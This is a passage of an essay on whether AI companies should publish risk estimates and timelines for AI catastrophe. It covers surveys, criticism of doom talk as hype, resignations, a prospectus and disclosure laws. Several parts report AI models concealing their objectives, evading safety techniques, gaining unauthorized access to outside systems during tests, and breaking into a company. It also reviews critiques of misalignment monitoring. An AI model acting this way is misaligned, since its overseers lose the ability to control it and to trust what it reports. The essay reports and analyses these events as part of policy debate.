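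The most awkward result comes from a side survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 2%. The researchers then showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". This change of format lowered the median to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of about 600,000. Nobody seems to have repeated this with AI experts, who may be harder to sway.

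The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the tournament's short-run questions that now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts if one must trust somebody. But they don't show that the experts' fears are justified, because accuracy on the short-run questions was not correlated with beliefs about existential risk.

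The newest results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, show how much the risk estimate depends on the timeline. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For the years to 2030 alone, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

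| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
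| 88 superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 10% |

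Definitions can matter even more than timelines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The institute's panel gave a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress. The two groups almost certainly had different kinds of catastrophe in mind.

An estimate can also seem to have independent support when it is only being repeated. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A leading company's published estimate would presumably join that data, and the models' answers would then start to look like independent confirmation of it.

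### Why a rough estimate can still be useful

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) by arguing that policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government that rushes or regulates a technology has guessed at its benefits and harms, whether or not it admits this, and she would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge.

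This applies more strongly to a company that is building the technology. Its decision to train the next model implies that it thinks the risk is below the level that would make it stop, but doesn't imply a precise estimate. Outsiders would like to know that level, and the company can't say it doesn't know the level as easily as it can say it doesn't know the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers nobody can justify. They grant that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want forecasts to come with an explanation of the process and the evidence. If a company published "somewhere between 2% and 20%" with its reasons, critics could examine them. For example, if one reason was that current safety tests would catch a deceptive model, people who study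 such tests could say whether that was true.

Doubt about the numbers also weakens arguments on both sides, as one reader told Narayanan and Kapoor. Their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and it is hard to see where better evidence for it would come from.

Much of the objection doesn't apply to timelines, because events show whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile if the milestone is well defined. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. Longer forecasts are less reliable. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and the answer was 17.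 The answers implied 34 years when the the question instead specified the years and asked for the probabilities.

### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch but presents the promised effects as bad instead of good. A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds accepts the claim its maker most wants advertisers to believe. Likewise, a chief executive who says his product has a 25% chance of going catastrophically wrong is also telling investors that it may be the most powerful product ever made.

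The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a related case in March 2023, in response to the pause letter that Musk had signed. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and encourages people to imagine a mind behind the text. They said it also draws attention away from existing harms: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, synthetic media that spread prejudice and degrade public information, and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, publishing a p(doom) does harm, because it invites the public to argue about a hypothetical apocalypse with the firms that should be answering for how they treat people now.

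Fear of AI catastrophe began long before the companies had anything to sell, which suggests that it isn't only a sales technique. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape the field of AI safety, has published papers on the danger since at least 2008. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives stronger evidence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, because he thinks the companies can't build superintelligence at all. Yet the more he talks to people connected to them, the more he believes that futurist ideas are their real motive.

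Employees have also made statements that are hard to explain as marketing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking a marketing advantage while they prepare to sell shares, so sincere fear and commercial interest may well coexist at these companies.

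Sincerity doesn't fully answer the charge of criti-hype, because a warning can flatter a product even if the speaker means every word. But the theory has trouble explaining why companies avoid official estimates. If warnings of catastrophe sold software, one would expect companies to advertise their estimates, and Anthropic's Olah wouldn't have shied away from an official distribution. The complaint that warnings exaggerate AI's powers is also weaker than it was in 2023, now that AI agents have broken into a real company on their own initiative.

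The worry that catastrophe estimates distract from other harms is harder to dismiss, though the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't seem distracted. Of those asked, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. A company could publish estimates for such harms alongside its catastrophe estimate, and many of those estimates would be easier to check.

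### Timelines, races and secrets

Publishing a short timeline could help make it come true, with less safety work along the way. If a leading company announced that it expected to automate its own research by next summer, rivals might cut their testing short to keep up. Investors might put large sums into all of these companies, and governments might decide that this is no time to regulate.

Goedecke writes that many people in the industry believe the first superintelligence would stop everyone else from building another, so they see second place as worthless. Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do while trying to win. He blames that attitude for the reckless testing at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

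This argument concerns an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. People can easily confuse this with a trade secret, whose release would mainly hurt the company that owns it. The date of a product launch is usually just a trade secret, but a training method that would bring dangerous systems closer may be both. Companies have an incentive to describe their trade secrets as hazards, because that makes withholding them sound public-spirited rather than self-interested.

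Anthropic and OpenAI have both given reasons related to an AI race for discretion, though not about risk estimates or timelines. In "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic warned that rapid progress might trigger competitive races, and said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing both competition and safety. It also reported that forecasters it had recruited expected that a later launch and quieter publicity would speed up the field less.

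Those statements concern research, technical details and a product launch. They don't show that either company holds back a timeline for fear of a race, and both have since published dates. Hassabis objected to false precision when he declined to give a risk figure, so attributing the race argument to Google DeepMind as well would be a guess.

The forecasting tournament's organizers left the risks from engineered and natural pathogens out of the main event because its funders were worried about information hazards. They asked about those risks afterwards in a one-off survey and published the medians, which they evidently judged safe to print. The danger probably lay in having participants spend months discussing in writing how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity.

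The same distinction applies to AI. A rival learns very little from "We expect to automate most of our research between 2027 and 2030", especially when outsiders can forecast benchmarks fairly well from public information. It could learn a lot from an account of the experiments behind that forecast. This counts against asking companies to publish their full reasons with every estimate, and a company might fairly show the most sensitive reasons only to a government or an independent reviewer.

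Withholding forecasts wouldn't stop the race, because companies already announce dates when it suits them. If they suppressed their forecasts but kept advertising their goals, investors would still hear that the technology was close, and the public would lose the more sober forecasts. Time to prepare is also valuable. In the 2026 panel, both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

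### The cost of going first

Greenblatt worried that customers would think the first company to publish was crazy. Another participant in that 2023 discussion imagined OpenAI announcing a 10% chance that its AGI would kill more than a billion people, while Meta kept dismissing such talk as fearmongering. The participant thought OpenAI would lose a lot of business, because no corporate customer wants to explain why it buys from a firm that may end the world. Regulators might also be harshest on the company that had published its estimate.

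Someone else in the discussion pointed out that Amodei had already named a figure of around 25% without any visible harm to Anthropic, and doubted that an obscure web page could do more damage than a chief executive speaking on stage. That is a fair point about customers, but lawyers and regulators may see it differently, because a company can disown an executive's offhand remark more easily than its own published estimate. The public and market reaction in 2026 is a better test than anything available in 2023.

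Campaigners can discourage AI leaders from speaking openly about risk by using their statements against them. In 2023, a group that opposed the companies' voluntary safety policies ran advertisements quoting AI leaders' admissions that things could go catastrophically wrong. One critic of the campaign compared the situation to a repeated game, arguing that activists who want companies to speak openly should reward openness, because punishing it will teach other executives to say nothing.

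The campaign's defenders thought the public was entitled to be outraged. Anybody who hears that a company sees a 10% chance of disaster will naturally ask why it is building the technology at all. A company that publishes an estimate should expect that question and have an answer ready, and campaigners can't be expected to keep quiet about the most important thing an executive has said. They can still quote it honestly by including the outcome it refers to and the conditions attached to it. The campaign didn't stop Amodei, at least, from giving his 25% estimate two years later.

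Greenblatt's own remedy was for the companies to publish simultaneously so that none had to stand alone, though he added that there might be antitrust issues. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because such agreements can raise prices or hold back output. An agreement to release risk estimates on the same day does neither, and the companies could probably defend it. Coordinating on timelines is legally riskier, because a company's forecast of what its systems will do next year is close to a product plan, and rivals who swap product plans can use them to slow down together. Some safety advocates would welcome a slowdown, but competition authorities look for that kind of coordination.

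The companies could reduce the legal risk by not dealing with each other. Each could send a sealed estimate to an independent body, which would publish them all at once. Someone outside the companies would define the outcome and date to be estimated. Publishing simultaneously would also stop companies from copying the first estimate. If the law required them to publish, they would not need an agreement.

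Neither arrangement protects the company with the highest number. If one firm says 15% and its competitors say 1%, the firm that said 15% will still attract the headlines and worry its customers. Each company would know this before sealing its estimate, and would have a reason to understate it.

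## What happened when companies disclosed risk, by choice and by law

Supporters and opponents of publication disagree about whether insiders hold beliefs about risk that their companies don't disclose, whether candour hurts a company, and whether other disclosures can substitute for a probability estimate. Events in the autumn of 2026 provided some evidence on each point.

### What insiders believe

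On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

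Several people still at Anthropic backed him. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marks said that senior staff are the most concerned and that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. Nolan reports that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity and said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

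Hubinger then qualified this estimate. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. His figure therefore combines the chance that such a system arrives within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone. He didn't say how likely he thought its arrival was. His overall figure of 10% would imply a 20% chance of extinction once the system exists if he put the chance of its arrival at 50%, but only slightly more than 10% if he thought its arrival nearly certain.

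Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened than they sound is harder to establish. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and outsiders can't check private conversations. Marks is better placed to know what senior staff think, but he was giving an impression, not survey results. And Amodei had already said on stage a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Hubinger added a definite outcome, a deadline and the admission that there was no plan.

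Still, these people had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, an odd thing to volunteer if he wanted to damage the company. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Many safety researchers are probably more worried than their employers' official language suggests, though it is less clear whether chief executives are too.

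Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It also said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models together. In the remarks City AM quotes, Anthropic does not address Hubinger's figure. If it had an official estimate, or even an anonymous staff survey, it could have told people whether his figure was typical.

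Politicians reacted within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for his colleagues. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on its development. He wrote that the talk ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way.

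The size of the reaction is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the year of Coxon's post, and to beliefs spreading because people keep hearing them. A company that publishes an estimate can't predict whether anyone will notice. Amodei's 25% estimate was higher than Coxon's, and he was more powerful, but it caused no comparable alarm in 2025.

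Many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications gaffe or fear marketing ahead of the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anyone who holds the marketing theory, a version of the criti-hype charge, has to explain why a company would advertise that it has no plan for controlling its future product. A gaffe is easier to believe, but the simplest explanation is that Hubinger said what he thought.

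Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, takes the posts at face value and finds them outrageous. He writes that Anthropic's staff say they are building something like a weapon of mass destruction and may be unable to prevent its accidental release, yet they carry on. Since he doesn't expect superintelligence, he thinks the real danger is a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and run for days without supervision. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue.

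Newport's anger doesn't depend on whether 10% is the right number, and Hubinger's short post didn't try to explain why the work continues. A reporter for Fortune (2026) made the milder complaint that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

### What candour costs

Seven weeks later, on 26 October, Anthropic had to describe the danger to investors when it published its prospectus, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares. The company and its directors can be liable if the document misleads people. The State of AI had argued in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for years with little consequence, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign their names to such statements.

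The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length is weak evidence of alarm. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Lawyers also have good reason to include too much, because investors can sue over an omitted risk.

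The best-known sentence is heavily qualified. As ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it, people "both within our organization" and outside have raised concerns about sufficiently advanced AI. Without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, such systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other passages are more concrete:

- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
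- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- Four models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their tasks.
- Anthropic may not recognize a significant acceleration in its own rate of development until afterwards.
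- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

The details come from Mills and from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, except for the passage on acceleration, which comes from Carpenter (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO statement*. They could be more useful to an outside forecaster than another p(doom). The fourth detail should also make readers cautious about any precise timeline from Anthropic, since a company that may not notice an acceleration while it is happening can hardly be sure of its dates.

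The passages of the prospectus that journalists have quoted contain no probability of catastrophe. Nolan mentions the range of 10 to 25%, but as Amodei's own estimate. The company had a plausible legal reason to leave a figure out. American law protects many corporate forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if the company attaches suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. Lawyers could have attacked a figure in the prospectus if it later looked too low.

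Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it would give up for safety. The prospectus states that some people have concerns, which is weaker than Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" in September and supports Mowshowitz's criticism. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Hubinger fears this process, and its place in the business plan casts doubt on Newport's claim that stopping would cost almost nothing.

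Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over staff visas as possible consequences, but said it expected to keep up its advocacy. It also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

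Some of this has already happened, but it is hard to say how much of it resulted from candour about catastrophe. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One federal court found the government's conduct retaliatory, and an appeals panel later upheld the designation. That dispute is about which uses Anthropic would allow, and a company can decide that separately from whether to publish a risk estimate.

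Chakravorti mainly objects that the prospectus counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone else. The idea isn't far-fetched, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. It also fits the strongest argument for publication, which concerns people who bear the risk but aren't shareholders.

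Despite the warnings, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The total rose to about $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). The offer price was $83. The shares closed at $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

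The price of Anthropic's shares doesn't show whether candour hurt the company, because nobody knows what they would have fetched if it had kept quiet, and investors had been hearing Amodei's estimates since 2023. Share prices are also a poor measure of extinction risk. If everyone dies, Anthropic's shares are worthless, but so are cash, government bonds and other companies' shares, so a buyer has no financial reason to mark down Anthropic in particular. Investors should care more about the regulation, lawsuits and lost contracts that a warning may bring, and those could take years to arrive.

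The evidence that candour was expensive is no stronger. The valuation fell well short of the $2 trillion once expected, but Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to a scandal at Nvidia and wider doubts about spending on AI. American share indexes were also at seven-month lows that day. The sale involved no official probability of catastrophe, so the cost of being the first company to publish one remains untested.

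### What the laws require

Outsiders might be able to estimate the probability of catastrophe from other documents, even if no company publishes its own estimate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

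Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from their public documents, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

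SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish a probability or a timeline. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, which is much smaller than what most p(doom) estimates cover. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a 5% estimate it sincerely believed would probably be safe, but one that published 0.1% while its own forecasts were far higher might not be.

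New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it requires large developers to publish much the same documents and allows similar redactions. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It doesn't require them to publish a probability or a timeline either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, companies with the most capable models estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, including loss of control. They may express the result as a percentage range or as a word such as "moderate".

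Under the code, a company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. This is close to what supporters of publication want, except that the company sends the estimate to the EU's AI Office. The public is entitled at most to summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

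| Rules | What the public can read | What only officials see | Probability | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summaries for new models | Risk from internal use; incident reports | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports | Not required | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model reports | Required, but words will do | Required, for the next risk tier |

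The European rules undermine the common objection that such forecasts are impossible to make. Companies can't easily maintain that objection if they can write down a dated forecast and defend it to a regulator, though they can still argue that publishing the forecast would be harmful.

### "Low" risk, and a second opinion

Anthropic publishes reports assessing the catastrophic risk from its current models. In its report on the situation as of July 2026, it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part about misalignment in high-stakes settings and published its findings on 20 October.

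METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR's agreement is less reassuring because it rests mostly on the models' limited capability, and every AI company is working to make its models more capable.

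METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them. But the public version left readers with too favourable an impression, and they learned this only because an independent reviewer had seen the withheld examples.

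Redwood Research made a similar argument in a critique of an earlier assessment. In April, Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos Preview model had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk, and argued that its tests would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research questioned how reliable such tests are, but said the tests aren't yet critical because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

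Anthropic's "low" and Hubinger's "above 10%" don't contradict each other, because the company was assessing existing models and Hubinger was forecasting what their successors might do over ten years. Someone who read only the risk report might think Anthropic was fairly relaxed, and someone who read only Hubinger's post might think today's Claude could kill them. Risk reports present evidence much better than p(doom) estimates do, but they can't replace a forecast about systems nobody has built. Readers can also disagree as widely about what "low" means as they did about "serious possibility" in 1951.

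### The outside scorecards

Two outside projects have tried to grade the companies. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scored them on what they did to prevent extreme risks. The original version had a small category for public statements, and companies scored points in it if their leaders understood and discussed such risks, including misalignment. Anthropic came first, with well under half of the available points. Stein-Perlman has since stopped updating the site, so its scores cover companies' behavior only up to 2025.

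The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 pause letter, publishes the AI Safety Index. The first edition appeared in December 2024, and two more followed in 2025. A panel of experts grades each company in six areas. The grade for information sharing covers whether the company publishes the rules it trains its models to follow, how it reports serious incidents, what it says about proposed safety laws and how openly its leaders talk about extreme risks. Publishing a probability isn't a separate item, so a chief executive who often speaks seriously about these risks can do well without giving a figure.

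In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers whether it has a credible plan for keeping control of AI at least as capable as humans. Nine months later, Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic didn't yet have such a plan for superintelligence.
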